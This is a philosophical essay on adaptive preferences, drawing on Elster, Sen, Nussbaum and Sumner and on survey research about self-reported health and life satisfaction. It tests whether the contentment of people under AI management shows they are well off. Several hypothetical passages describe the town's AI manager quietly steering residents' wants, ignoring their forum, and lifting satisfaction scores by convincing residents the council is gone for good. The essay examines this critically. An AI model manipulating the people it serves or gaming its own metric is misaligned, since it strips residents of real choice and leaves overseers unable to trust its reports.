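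The economist John Harsanyi thought that a person's own preferences are the final test of what is good for them. But he counted only their "true" preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice. Nussbaum asks what that state of mind is. Vasanti's terror of her husband presumably rules it out, and Jayamma's long habit of expecting little should too. A test that excludes such states of mind has to require freedom from fear and from hierarchy, and a sense of one's own worth. Nussbaum argues that anyone who adds these requirements is relying on a view of how people ought to live, as well as correcting preferences.

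Nussbaum makes the same point with videos. SEWA's members make films showing poor women in roles such as health worker, and women who watch them gain the confidence to try. Nussbaum counts this as progress. But other videos could also change viewers' preferences, by teaching women to stay indoors or that they exist to be abused. She doubts that any purely formal test could tell the good change from the bad one. The same doubt would apply to anything the system told the town's residents about itself, since informing people also influences them.

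The philosopher Richard Brandt tried harder to keep values out of his account of rational desire. He proposed "cognitive psychotherapy", in which people repeatedly confront the facts without rewards, pressure from authority or evaluative language, and he considered a desire rational if it survived this. Brandt expected the therapy to remove an aversion to collecting garbage or to marrying someone of another race, because people get such aversions from their culture and not from experience. Nussbaum replies that children might also need their culture to teach them an aversion to cruelty or a love of free speech, and a therapy that removed whatever culture had taught would remove these too.

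Laundering also assumes that people have better preferences underneath the ones they act on. Nussbaum doubts this because of a short story by Rabindranath Tagore, in which a young husband loves his wife and sees that his family's cruelty is destroying her health. He could take her away, but his father forbids it, and she dies. The husband knows all the facts, but he says that ages of tradition run in his blood. Nussbaum thinks he may have no freer preferences beneath his habits for more reflection to uncover.

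Nussbaum's arguments work best against Harsanyi and Brandt themselves, because both wanted conclusions that their methods could not support. Someone more stubborn could accept whatever the method implies, and say that if a fully informed and unafraid Jayamma still preferred her old wages, they were good enough for her. But Nussbaum thinks that lacking a basic capability matters in itself, whether or not the person minds. Adding more information to the test won't settle that disagreement.

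### Nussbaum's list

If laundering preferences relies on values anyway, Nussbaum would rather state those values openly. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), an article for a symposium on Sen's philosophy, she wrote that some existing preferences are "actually bad bases for social policy". She proposes instead a list of central capabilities that every government should secure for each citizen up to some threshold.

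*Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* (2003) lists ten capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; living with other species; play; and control over one's environment. Practical reason means being able to form one's own idea of a good life and reflect critically on it. Control over one's environment includes being able to own property and to take part effectively in the political choices that govern one's life. The town fails the requirement of political participation, however high its satisfaction figures are, though it may do better than most real places on health and shelter.

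Nussbaum gives informed desire a supporting role in her list, partly as evidence and partly as justification. She rejects the view, which she calls platonism, that whether people want something has no bearing on whether it is good. An early version of the list, for example, said little about property, which she had regarded as a mere instrument. She gave it a larger place after women in India persuaded her that owning land in their own names mattered a great deal. Scandinavian colleagues proposed the entry on other species because they thought no life could be truly human without a relationship to them. Some South Asian participants disliked animals and thought the idea was a romantic flourish. Nussbaum kept the entry but says that this disagreement should lower our confidence in it.

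Nussbaum also relies on Elster's rule of thumb that people rarely reverse a preference they have learnt. Women who have learnt to read don't want to become illiterate again, and she doubts that Vasanti's story could plausibly happen in reverse. Some women do go back to traditional lives or to wearing a veil, but she points out that they seldom campaign to take the choice away from everyone else. One Pakistani woman, Hamida Khala, regretted having given up the veil but still strongly opposed making it compulsory.

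This evidence comes from a handful of favourable cases. Nussbaum also raises a more serious problem, which is that any regime could justify itself by pointing to desires it had produced. She answers that culture can blunt but never wholly remove some desires, such as those for food, security, health and the use of one's reason, and that regimes that thwart them tend to be unstable. This is convincing for hunger but less so for political participation, which many people have lived without and which residents of a comfortable town might never miss. If a system could shape desires much more thoroughly than any culture has, long-term stability would no longer be good evidence that it was meeting people's needs.

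### Three different complaints

All three authors were arguing against utilitarianism, and all three thought that wants can shrink to fit people's circumstances. But Elster's complaint is about how a want was formed. Sen and Nussbaum object to using its satisfaction as a measure of how someone fares, wherever the want came from. (Sen supported his case with a health survey of widows and widowers near Calcutta.)

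A preference can be adaptive by Elster's definition without giving Sen or Nussbaum reason to distrust it. As a child, Nussbaum wanted to be the best opera singer in the world. She gave up the idea without deliberately planning to, and she was not free to have the career. On her reading of Elster, this makes her new preference adaptive, but she thinks she is probably none the worse for it. The same goes for a man of five feet four who gives up on professional basketball. Neither of them has lost anything that people have a right to, so there is no reason to distrust their satisfaction on that account.

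Suppose a slave reads the Stoics and deliberately trains himself to be content. Elster would call this character planning and would not object to how the slave came to want so little. But the slave still can't leave, own property or refuse an order, and Sen and Nussbaum would say his contentment is almost no evidence of how free or well treated he is.

Nussbaum notes that Sen's cases also include people who never gave anything up. A girl whose family has always told her that school is for boys may never have wanted to go. Elster's ranking test doesn't work for her, or for the children born in the town after the council closed, because it relies on an earlier want that they don't have. Sen and Nussbaum can still ask whether she could go to school, or whether those children could take part in a decision, move away or find out how the system works.

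Sen and Nussbaum do not directly examine how people come by their wants, which is the strength of Elster's approach. If an AI system gave everyone good health, schooling and a vote but quietly steered what they wanted, most of the capabilities on Nussbaum's list would be in place. Practical reason, which is also on her list, might be missing, but we could tell only by asking, as Elster does, where those wants came from.

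### Who decides what counts?

An outsider who discounts people's satisfaction seems to be putting their own values in its place. Nussbaum reports that feminists often face this charge: who are they to tell women what is good for them? (Whether it is disrespectful to call contented people's preferences deformed is a further question.)

Sen's lectures partly answer the charge of paternalism. Paternalism would mean rejecting a person's own assessment of their life, which may differ from how satisfied they are, so rejecting satisfaction as a measure is not in itself paternalistic. This works for the resident who misses the council but has learnt to be happy, though it helps less with Jayamma, whose judgement had adapted along with her feelings. Sen also allowed for assessing lives by standards that a society widely shares, but a whole society can adapt to deprivation too.

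Nussbaum replies by limiting what her list of capabilities demands. The list is open to revision, and each country can specify the general entries in its own way. People must have the capabilities but are free not to use them. The American Amish, for instance, believe it is wrong to take part in politics, yet they can support a right to vote that they never exercise. She adds that justifying the list does not entitle anyone to impose it on other states by force.

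Nussbaum also says that people from many cultures, discussing her list without intimidation, have largely agreed on it. Their agreement gives the list some support, but less than it first appears to, because she asks for discussions among equals who are free of fear and secure against desperate need. She acknowledges that these conditions are closely related to items on the list. People who had none of the listed goods could hardly have joined the discussion on those terms.

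Sen has refused to draw up a list of this kind. Sen (2004), in *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason*, warned against building "a mausoleum" for one fixed and final list to serve every purpose. He thinks people have to select and weigh the relevant capabilities for each purpose through public discussion, since measuring poverty and defining human rights may call for different ones. Sen (2005), in *Human Rights and Capabilities*, held that this discussion can't stop at national borders, so he isn't simply deferring to local opinion.

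Nussbaum argues that Sen can't avoid commitments for long, because freedoms conflict and a society has to decide which ones to protect. The freedom of rich people to fund political campaigns weakens everyone else's vote, and the freedom of firms to pollute limits other people's freedom to enjoy clean surroundings. In a discussion in 2001, Sen answered that freedom is always good in itself, though people can use it badly, as men can use their strength to beat women. Nussbaum replied that some freedoms are unjust by definition, such as a husband's freedom to rape his wife without penalty. She also argues that letting each nation decide whether girls are entitled to education would bring back the deference to existing preferences that Sen has always opposed.

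Sen's method would require a real public discussion, but the town has only a monthly forum that the system ignores. Before residents could answer his question, someone would have to give them a place to argue and information that the system hadn't selected. Nussbaum could already say that the town falls short, but she would be relying on a standard that its residents had no part in setting. After discussing it freely for a year, they might decide that they would rather not be bothered with government. Nussbaum's list would let them skip every meeting and election, but it would still require that elections be held and that residents be able to change who, or what, is in charge.

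## Do people living under constraint in fact report contentment?

The argument from contentment begins with a forecast that people under AI management would be content. The best evidence for this forecast comes from people who lost options for other reasons, such as poverty, unemployment, illness or a new law. Elster, Sen and Nussbaum argued mostly from individual lives and a fable, though Sen also used some figures.

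### Widows and widowers at Singur

In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed Singur, near Calcutta. Lal and Seal published the results in *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (1949). Sen later pointed out that close to half of the widowers described themselves as ill or in "indifferent" health, compared with only 2.5% of the widows. None of the widows chose "indifferent", the more subjective answer.

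Sen did not believe that the widows were really so much healthier. One reason for doubt is that Indian households generally treated women badly, so widows are unlikely to have been in almost perfect health a year after a famine. *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (Sen, 1987) illustrates this treatment with population figures. Women tend to outlive men when both get similar food and medical care, and Europe and North America had about 106 women for every 100 men, while India had about 93. Sen calculated that India would have had about 30 million more women with Africa's ratio.

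But the widows' answers have several possible explanations. A widow may have been ill without noticing, or she may have felt ill and seen no point in telling an official. Someone else may have answered for her, since Indian health surveys often take answers from another member of the household (Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap 2017, *Morbidity in India since 1944*). Sen also mentions that a rural Indian woman may find a question about her own welfare unintelligible and answer about her family's instead. Any of these would lower the number of complaints, but only some involve a widow who had come to accept her condition.

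The survey was also about health, not satisfaction with life, and it covered one small area in an unusual year. It supports Sen's claim that complaints are a poor guide to deprivation, but it is weaker evidence that the widows were content.

The town's survey has a similar problem if the system that allocates the flats also collects the answers. A dissatisfied resident might tick "satisfied" because she sees no use in complaining or worries about what would happen if she did.

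### Why Kerala reports more illness than Bihar

Sen made another comparison, covering many more people, in a 2002 *British Medical Journal* editorial that Srinivasan and colleagues quote at length. Kerala had the highest literacy in India and long life expectancy, but its people reported far more illness than those of any other state. People in Bihar, where schools and medical facilities were very poor, reported some of the lowest rates. Americans reported even higher rates than Keralans for the same illnesses. Sen inferred that people with schooling and doctors recognise illnesses that others take to be a natural state.

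Srinivasan and colleagues found the same pattern in national surveys from the 1950s to 2014. People in Kerala, Tamil Nadu and Punjab consistently reported more illness than the national average, while people in Bihar, Assam and Rajasthan consistently reported much less. But the surveys are not fully comparable. The early ones counted people as ill if they were confined to bed or couldn't carry on their normal activities, while later ones counted any departure from a person's sense of being well, which leaves much more room for the differences in perception that interested Sen.

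Kerala may also really have more illness, because its people live longer and old people are ill more often. Srinivasan and colleagues describe a study of Kerala in which people over sixty had about four times the odds of reporting an ailment compared with younger adults. Kerala's illness figures include someone who survives to seventy with diabetes, while Bihar's leave out someone who died at forty. So a state could have longer lives and more illness even if everybody judged their own health perfectly.

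To get round such differences between states, *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?* (Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues, 2009) compared people of different social standing across India. If deprivation stops people from noticing illness, those with no education should report no more of it than the best educated, even though they are probably sicker. The study used nationally representative surveys from 1995–96, 1998–99 and 2004 and four measures, including sickness in the last fifteen days and how people rated their overall health.

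People with no education reported worse health on all four measures. Srinivasan and colleagues report that this group had about 1.5 times the odds of reporting any illness and about 2.5 times the odds of having been sick in the last fifteen days. Subramanian and colleagues concluded that self-reported health deserves a "less dismissive and pessimistic view". Srinivasan and colleagues ran a similar test on 2014 survey data and also found that people of lower social and economic status reported more illness.

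The evidence is mixed. *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* cites Indian surveys in which wealthier people reported more illness than poorer people, although poorer people die younger. Education and wealth are different measures of advantage, and wealthier people may report more illness because they can afford doctors who diagnose it. Still, deprived Indians do not always keep quiet about their health, contrary to a strong reading of Singur.

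Even if the poor report more illness than the rich, they may still underreport it. Suppose that 60 out of every 100 people with no schooling are ill and 30 know it, while 25 out of every 100 graduates are ill and 20 know it. A survey would correctly show that the people with no schooling were sicker, but it would show a gap of 10 per 100 instead of 35.

### Checking the answers against a blood pressure cuff

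To find out how much illness people miss, researchers have to examine the same people they question. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, used 2010 survey data on 1,149 people aged 45 to 85 from Punjab, Rajasthan, Kerala and Karnataka. Survey staff asked them whether a health professional had ever told them they had high blood pressure or chronic lung disease, then took three blood pressure readings and measured how much air they could force out of their lungs in one second.

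People greatly underreported both diseases. Onur and Velamuri estimated that a study using people's answers instead of the tests would miss more than 80% of the effect of either disease on an outcome such as earnings. A comparable estimate for high blood pressure in England was 68%, so the problem is worse in India but not unique to it. When researchers in Ontario compared survey answers with medical records for thirteen diseases, they found that more than half of the people with each disease had not reported it.

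However, the question was about diagnoses, not feelings. A woman who has never seen a doctor has to answer no, even if she is breathless. High blood pressure often has no symptoms, so a man who has it may accurately report that he feels fine without knowing he is ill. Onur and Velamuri attribute the underreporting to limited access to medical care and poor knowledge of health, not resignation.

According to *Emerging trends and patterns of self-reported morbidity in India*, reported illness doubled between 1995 and 2014, and reports of heart and circulatory disease rose almost sevenfold. Indians were living longer during those years, so they can hardly have become twice as unhealthy. An ageing population and changes in how the surveys classified diseases must account for some of the rise, but people may also have reported more illness partly because they had learned to see their conditions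 as problems, much like Nussbaum's village women.

These Indian studies support Sen's distrust of self-reports as a measure of health, but they do not show that poor people are content. The finding that uneducated people report more illness suggests that many notice much of what is wrong. In the town, the equivalent of an undiagnosed illness would be a harm that residents couldn't detect without outside help. For example, they could be sincerely satisfied for years with a clinic that missed more cancers than it should.

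### Falling into poverty

Researchers can more easily study whether deprived people become content by following the same people for years than by comparing different people, because one person's seven out of ten may mean the same as another's five. In a panel study, researchers interview the same people repeatedly and can compare each person's answers with their earlier ones. They can then look for hedonic adaptation, the return of mood or life satisfaction towards its earlier level after circumstances change.

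Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2014), in *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, used interviews with almost 54,000 people in Germany between 1985 and 2012. Every year, people rated their satisfaction with life "all things considered" from 0 to 10, and the average was close to 7. The economists counted people as poor if their income, adjusted for household size, was below 60% of the national median. About 12% of the yearly answers came from people who were poor at the time.

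They then estimated how much lower a person's satisfaction was in poor years than in other years, allowing for changes in age, work, marriage and other circumstances. The estimated loss was 0.138 + 0.429 × *d* points, where *d* is the share of the poverty line that the household lacks, so it was 0.138 points just below the line and grew as income fell further.

| Household income | *d* | Loss of life satisfaction |
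|---|---|---|
| Just below the poverty line | 0 | 0.14 |
| 24% below (the average for the poor) | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Half the poverty line | 0.5 | 0.35 |

The smallest of these losses in satisfaction is about as large as the gain from getting married, and the largest is about as large as the fall when a couple separates. Clark and colleagues found that "poverty starts bad and stays bad", with little sign that satisfaction recovered while people stayed poor. The result held up when they changed the statistical model and when they allowed for possible differences between people who stay poor for a long time and those who don't. How far people adapted depended somewhat on why they had become poor, but no single cause explained the general lack of adaptation.

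A shifting scale is unlikely to explain this result. People who have been poor for years might come to mean less by a seven on the scale, so their answers would rise although they felt no better. Psychologists distinguish this from real adaptation, in which the feelings themselves recover. Either process would have raised the answers, but they hardly rose.

However, a person can notice a loss and still report being fairly satisfied. Someone who would otherwise score 7 would score about 6.65 when living on half the poverty line, and most people would read that as satisfied. So people under constraint can report contentment even if they haven't adapted to the constraint. If the town's survey counted everyone above the middle of the scale as satisfied, it could easily miss a loss as large as the one people suffer when they separate.

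Clark and colleagues report that an earlier analysis of the same German panel, by Di Tella and colleagues, found that satisfaction adapted completely to changes in income within four years. Most of those changes would have left people above the poverty line. People seem to get used to having somewhat more or less money, but not to poverty.

Di Tella and colleagues found no such adaptation to changes in the prestige of a person's occupation. This is evidence against the expectation that people will adjust easily to a loss of standing as long as their income holds up. But a change of occupation affects one person's rank among others, while AI management might take the same influence away from everyone at once. We can't tell from the German results whether people would mind that less.

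The German panel is also a limited test of Sen's claim, because his main examples are people who had been deprived for a long time, often from birth. Clark and colleagues could measure the effect of falling into poverty only on people whose income crossed the poverty line, since people who were poor at every interview had no better year for comparison. They observed each person for a little over eight years on average. The German poor also lived among people with more money, and many had some prospect of rejoining them. So the study shows that newly poor people in a rich country don't settle into contentment, but this may not hold for someone like Jayamma, who had never earned a fair wage at the brick kiln.

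### Losing a job or an ability

Researchers have used the same method to study other events in Germany, Britain and Australia. Clark and colleagues report that people adapt to many life events, but not to unemployment. Among people still out of work, the long-term unemployed were no more satisfied than those who had lost their jobs recently.

Part of the reason may be that unemployed people are expected to look for work. The economists Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb used the German panel to follow long-term unemployed people who reached retirement. Their days changed little, since they had no job before or after, but their life satisfaction rose considerably. The economists' explanation was that retired people no longer fail to meet the expectation that adults should work. It may also have helped that they no longer had to wonder whether they would find a job. If AI systems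 took over most work and nobody expected people to have jobs any more, joblessness might hurt less than it does today, though this study is only indirect evidence for that.

Disability is often treated as the standard example of successful adaptation, largely because of a 1978 study by Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman. They interviewed 29 people paralysed in accidents, along with lottery winners and a comparison group. The paralysed people rated their present happiness at 2.96 on a scale from 0 to 5, which was higher than many readers expected but considerably lower than the comparison group's 3.82. Because nobody had interviewed the accident victims before their injuries, the study couldn't show how far they had recovered.

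Later researchers had data from before and after people became disabled. The psychologist Richard Lucas studied 679 people in the German panel and 272 in a similar British one who became disabled and remained so. He reported in 2007 that their satisfaction fell by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations, a moderate to very large drop, and that they adapted little over the following years. In 2008 the economists Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee also analysed the British panel, but estimated that people recovered about 30% of the loss after a severe disability and about 50% after a moderate one.

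Two analyses that draw on the same panel can disagree this much because the answer depends on whom researchers count as disabled and how they model the passing years. Neither result supports the popular idea that people get used to anything. (Whether outsiders should trust disabled people's reports of satisfaction is a separate question.)

| Change | Evidence | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary changes in income | German panel | Full within about four years |
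| Falling into poverty | Almost 54,000 people, Germany, 1985–2012 | Little |
| Unemployment | German panel | None while it lasts |
| Disability | British and German panels | Between little and about half |

### Warming to what is going to happen

People in panel studies become poor or ill for many reasons, so researchers can't tell which feature of a constraint makes people accept it. Psychologists have therefore run experiments in which they vary what people believe about a restriction or event.

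Shortly before the 2000 US presidential election, the psychologists Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost gave people different forecasts of the result and asked how desirable a Bush or a Gore presidency would be. Democrats and Republicans rated a candidate's presidency as more desirable when they had read that he was likely to win, even if he belonged to the other party. They were therefore making the best of bad news as well as playing down what they were unlikely to get. People without a party preference showed no such pattern. In a second experiment, the researchers told students about possible changes to their tuition fees. The students rated an outcome as more desirable when it was likelier, but only if the change was large.

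These results are consistent with Elster's account, in which people adjust their wants to relieve a tension, because people with little at stake have little tension to relieve. They also show that adaptation can begin before anything has happened.

In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen described a statistical flaw in older experiments on a related effect. Since the 1950s, psychologists had asked people to rate some items, choose between two they had rated about equally, and then rate the items again. People typically liked the chosen item more afterwards and the rejected item less, so psychologists concluded that choosing had changed what people wanted.

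Chen and Risen pointed out that the same result could appear if nobody's preferences had changed. Suppose a woman, a little carelessly, rates a kettle and a toaster 6 out of 10 each, though she likes the kettle slightly more. She is then likely to choose the kettle. If she rates them more accurately the second time, the kettle may get 7 and the toaster 5. She preferred the kettle all along, and her choice was evidence of that. When Chen and Risen had people give both sets of ratings before choosing, the chosen item still gained on the rejected one. Researchers have since designed experiments that avoid the problem, and a 2021 meta-analysis of them found that choosing does change preferences modestly.

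The election experiment avoids this flaw because the researchers decided which forecast each person read, so participants' own preferences couldn't sort them into groups. But it dates from a period when psychologists rarely registered their hypotheses in advance, and many well-known results from that period have failed to replicate. One of them comes from research on cognitive dissonance, a theory on which Kay and colleagues drew. In 2024, a team of 39 laboratories reported on a classic experiment in which people write an essay against their own views. Under the theory, people who feel free to refuse should change their minds more, but the team found no such difference. The election result didn't depend on anyone's sense of having chosen, so this finding doesn't refute it, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on any one experiment of this type.

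### Certain and nearly certain restrictions

People don't always come to like something because they are told it is likely. Threats to their freedom can instead make them angry and keener on whatever they are about to lose, which psychologists call reactance. Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons suggested in 2012 that how people respond depends on whether the restriction is certain.

In one experiment, participants read that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would make people safer. Some also read that the lower limits would definitely become law, others read that they probably would but that there was a small chance they wouldn't, and a comparison group read nothing about a law. Participants told that the law was certain favoured lower limits more than the comparison group did, while those told that it might not pass favoured them less. A second experiment, about restrictions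 on using a mobile phone while driving, produced a similar split.

A small chance of escape therefore seems to have affected attitudes more than its size would justify. However, the experiments were short and the laws were hypothetical, so participants were judging a policy they were not living under.

Laurin later looked for the effect outside the laboratory, and in 2018 reported three studies comparing people's attitudes in the days just before and just after a change. People viewed San Francisco's ban on selling plastic water bottles on city property more favourably once it was in force. After Ontario banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, smokers remembered having smoked less in those places than they had reported just before the ban. Americans viewed Donald Trump more favourably just after his 2017 inauguration than just before.

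In all three cases people had known for weeks or months what was coming. A few days is hardly enough time to see whether new rules work, so Laurin's explanation, that people rationalise what has become their reality, is plausible. Laurin preregistered the hypothesis for one of the studies, which makes it less likely that the result came from searching the data for a pattern. But news coverage can also change in the week that a ban or a presidency begins, and a shift in attitudes that appears within days may not last for months.

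### What makes adaptation more likely

Two further studies suggest that finality affects more than opinions about policy. In 2002, Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert reported an experiment with students on a photography course, who made two prints and had to give one up. Some could change their minds over the following days, while others had to decide for good. Those who couldn't swap liked their prints more. But when students could choose between a course that allowed swaps and one that didn't, most chose the one that allowed swaps, even though it would leave them less satisfied.

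In the other study, Dylan Smith, George Loewenstein and colleagues followed patients who had just had a colostomy, an operation after which waste leaves the body through an opening in the abdomen. Over the next six months, patients whose colostomy was permanent became more satisfied with their lives, while those who could hope for a reversal did not. The study was small and the two groups had different illnesses to begin with, but the result is consistent with the speed limit experiment.

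Finality can't be the whole explanation, since many of the disabled people Lucas followed had conditions that would never improve, and their satisfaction stayed low. A permanent disability can keep causing pain or make it harder to earn a living, whatever the person thinks of it. Poverty also causes new trouble with every bill, and someone who stops wanting a car is still just as cold in an unheated flat. In the experiments, by contrast, people only had to accept a rule or a president, which had little effect on their daily lives.

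People seem most likely to become content with a constraint when they regard it as final and it doesn't keep hurting them. Life in the town could meet both conditions, so the forecast that people there would report contentment is quite plausible. It is more plausible than the claim that poor people become content with poverty. Much of the satisfaction would come from the flats and clinics, and some of the rest might come from having no alternative.

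Satisfaction may also depend on whether residents believe the arrangement is final. The speed limit experiment suggests that any who saw a small chance of getting the council back might value it more, and they might well be among the dissatisfied 8%. A system trying to raise satisfaction scores could do so by persuading these residents that the council was gone for good, without improving anything in their lives.

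Applying these findings to AI management means extrapolating from temporary or partial constraints. The longest German histories cover 28 years, and the people in them could still vote, move away or complain about the government. San Francisco could repeal its ban, and American presidents leave office. Patients with permanent colostomies could still talk to people who lived without one. No researcher could study people who had lost a power that nobody else had either.

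These studies also can't show whether contentment would last. People who warm to a new rule within a week might resent it ten years later, when they have lost something because of it that they hadn't foreseen, or they might stop thinking about it. The panel and field studies also need an answer from before the change, so they would fail for the town's children, as Elster's ranking test does. Researchers could only compare those children with people in a place that hadn't changed, if one still existed.

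## When is satisfaction evidence of wellbeing?

Satisfaction may be part of wellbeing, or only a sign of something else that it usually accompanies. It could be like relief from pain, which is itself a way of being better off. Or it could be like a good appetite, which is usually a sign of health but isn't part of it, so a drug that makes a sick person hungry leaves them just as sick.

If satisfaction is part of wellbeing, it still contributes to wellbeing after a person has adapted to their circumstances, but if it is only a sign of wellbeing, adaptation can make it unreliable. The person would feel satisfied whether or not the rest of their life was going well.

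### What adapted satisfaction shows on each theory

For a hedonist, an adapted life that is truly pleasant is a good life. Many people find this hard to accept about a contented slave or the overworked but happy person Sen described. Petersen (2008), in *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?*, suggests that the hedonist can reply that we have trouble imagining such lives. This reply is less convincing about the town, where the flats are warm and nobody is afraid, because someone who wouldn't want their child to grow up there may be imagining the residents' comfort accurately.

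Adaptation can also change people's survey answers without making their days more pleasant, in which case even a hedonist has to say they are no better off.

For a desire theorist, it matters which wants count. Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence*, describes a version in which people benefit from getting what they want while they still want it. The resident who used to love the town council and now loves her allotment does well on this version. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick described another version, in which a person's future good is what they would want now if they could foresee and vividly imagine the results of every choice open to them. Before the council closed, she might have ranked a future on the council above one on the allotment. Today she might rank them the other way round, and the theory gives no reason to prefer her earlier answer.

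If only informed wants count towards wellbeing, people's satisfaction is evidence of wellbeing only to the extent that knowing more wouldn't change what they want. This casts doubt on the satisfaction of residents who wrongly think the monthly forum affects the budget, but not on that of residents who know what they have lost and no longer mind.

A desire theorist might also discount wants that come from outside the person. *Autonomy, Value, and Conditioned Desire* discusses "alien" desires, which people do not see as part of themselves, and notes that most of us think satisfying them creates no value. But an adapted want usually feels like one's own. A resident who had come to prefer a quiet life would probably be offended to hear that preference called alien.

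On an objective list theory, satisfaction is a sign of the other goods on the list only if people tend to be dissatisfied without them. The German panel suggests that satisfaction is some sign of not being poor, because people who fell into poverty became less satisfied and stayed that way. It is much less clear that satisfaction is a sign of having a say in government.

*Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025) mentions a fourth, less popular kind of theory, based on life satisfaction. In its simplest form, people fare well if they are satisfied with their lives, so sincerely satisfied residents are faring well by definition. This theory supports the argument from contentment at least as well as hedonism does. It is also very vulnerable to the problem of adaptation, because it implies that anything that lowers people's standards can make them better off.

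### Sumner's two conditions

In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), the philosopher L. W. Sumner argued that wellbeing consists in authentic happiness. On his view, people are the authority on how well their lives are going, provided that their satisfaction is informed and autonomous. He wanted to respect people's own view of their lives without counting them as better off for having lowered their standards.

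The information condition deals with cases like the deceived businessman, who dies believing that his family loves him and his company is thriving. In fact his wife was unfaithful, his children were nice to him because they wanted the car, and his partner embezzled the company's money. Hedonists have to say that his life went very well. Sumner thought that the businessman's satisfaction lacks authority because he was not endorsing the life he actually had. The condition requires people to know enough about the things that matter to them that learning more would not change how they judge their lives.

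The autonomy condition is meant to deal with adaptation. Sumner discussed the same kinds of people as Sen, such as the hopeless beggar and the dominated housewife. He thought their problem was that they had never had the chance to form their own values, though they might not be missing any information. As Petersen reads him, satisfaction doesn't count as wellbeing if it comes from something like coercion, indoctrination or exploitation. Both conditions apply only to people who are capable of meeting them, so a baby's contentment counts without meeting either.

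Under the information condition, we would tell the town's residents that the system ignores their forum, then ask again whether they are satisfied. Under the autonomy condition, we would also have to determine whether the system had shaped the standards they use to judge their lives. If it had, their satisfaction would not show that they were faring well, but we could not conclude that they were miserable.

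Petersen objects that the businessman might prefer not to know, because he doesn't want to risk his happiness, and then fewer people would deny that he fares well. Sumner also allows him to decide, once he knows the truth, whether those years went well, so he might call them a farce or say that his life was great anyway. Petersen asks which informed judgement has authority if a person's judgements differ. The businessman might call his life a farce on the day he finds out and feel quite differently ten years later.

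In another of Petersen's cases, a man points a gun at you, counts to ten and walks away. You have never been so frightened, but the gun was a toy. Your terror rested on a false belief, so on a strict reading of the information condition it didn't make you worse off, which is absurd. Sumner could say that suffering counts whatever caused it and that only satisfaction has to be informed, but he would then need a reason for treating them differently.

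Sumner did not give a full account of autonomy. *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem* describes a general difficulty for theories that base wellbeing on people's own attitudes. Such theories have to separate sound attitudes from flawed ones, which is hard to do without taking away the authority they give the individual.

### How much a report should change our minds

On most of these theories, a report of satisfaction is at least partly a sign of wellbeing, and we can work out how good a sign it is. Suppose we think a resident is equally likely to be faring well or badly, and she then reports that she is satisfied. To update our odds that she is faring well, we multiply them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the report if she is faring well divided by its probability if she is faring badly.

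If 90% of people who are faring well report satisfaction and 30% of people who are faring badly do too, the likelihood ratio is 3. In a group with 100 people of each kind, 90 of the 120 reports of satisfaction would come from people who are faring well, so a report of satisfaction would raise the probability that someone in the group is faring well from 50% to 75%.

Now suppose that people who are faring badly adapt, until 80% of them report satisfaction. Of the 170 satisfied reports, 90 come from people who are faring well, so a report raises the probability that someone is faring well only from 50% to 53%. If an AI manager makes satisfied reports equally common in both groups, the probability stays at 50%, and a report is no evidence of wellbeing.

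| Satisfied, if faring well | Satisfied, if faring badly | Likelihood ratio of a satisfied report | Faring well, given "satisfied" | Faring badly, given "dissatisfied" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 3 | 75% | 88% |
| 90% | 80% | 1.13 | 53% | 67% |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 98% | 90% | 1.09 | 52% | 83% |

These percentages are invented, but they show why complaints can be more informative than praise. In the last row, 92% of residents are satisfied and 8% are dissatisfied. Almost everyone reports satisfaction, so a satisfied report has a ratio of only 1.09 and is almost no evidence of wellbeing. But 10% of the people who are faring badly complain, compared with 2% of those who are faring well, so a complaint has a ratio of 5 in favour of faring badly.

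Complaints can be a good sign. The village women Nussbaum met complained more as their lives improved, because they had begun to expect clean water. If 20% of people who are faring well complain and only 10% of those faring badly do, a complaint is evidence that someone is faring well.

The 92% figure is also compatible with very different towns. If 98% of residents who are faring well report satisfaction and 30% of the others do, then about 91% of residents are faring well. If 90% of the others do, only 25% are. Surveying more people would make the 92% more precise but wouldn't help us tell these towns apart. For that, we would need to know how often people who are faring badly report satisfaction, and we can't learn that from the answers themselves.

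Merely suspecting that the manager has influenced reports of satisfaction makes them weaker evidence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that reports are honest and unadapted, as in the first row, and a 50% chance that the manager has made them equally common among people faring well and badly, as in the third. On average, 60% of people who are faring badly would then report satisfaction, and a report would raise the probability of faring well to 60% rather than 75%. An anonymous survey run by outsiders would remove some of the suspicion, because residents would be less afraid to complain, but those who had really stopped minding how badly they were faring would still report satisfaction.

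People with different theories of wellbeing can also draw different conclusions from the same reports, even when they agree about how people answer and feel. Between the first row and the second, the number of badly-off people who report satisfaction rises from 30 to 80. An objective list theorist says that the extra 50 still lack important goods and have merely stopped complaining, so the share of the 170 satisfied people who are faring well is still 53%. If those 50 now truly enjoy their lives, a hedonist says that they are faring well too, which raises the share to 140 of 170, or 82%.

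### Changing the world or changing the person

We can expect a manager to affect satisfaction figures because there are two ways to satisfy a preference. As the philosopher Alexandra Zinke points out in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, we can change the world to fit the preference or change the preference to fit the world. If Ann has a banana and wants an apple, we can give her an apple or get her to want the banana. Someone who cares only about the amount of preference satisfaction has no reason to favour either method.

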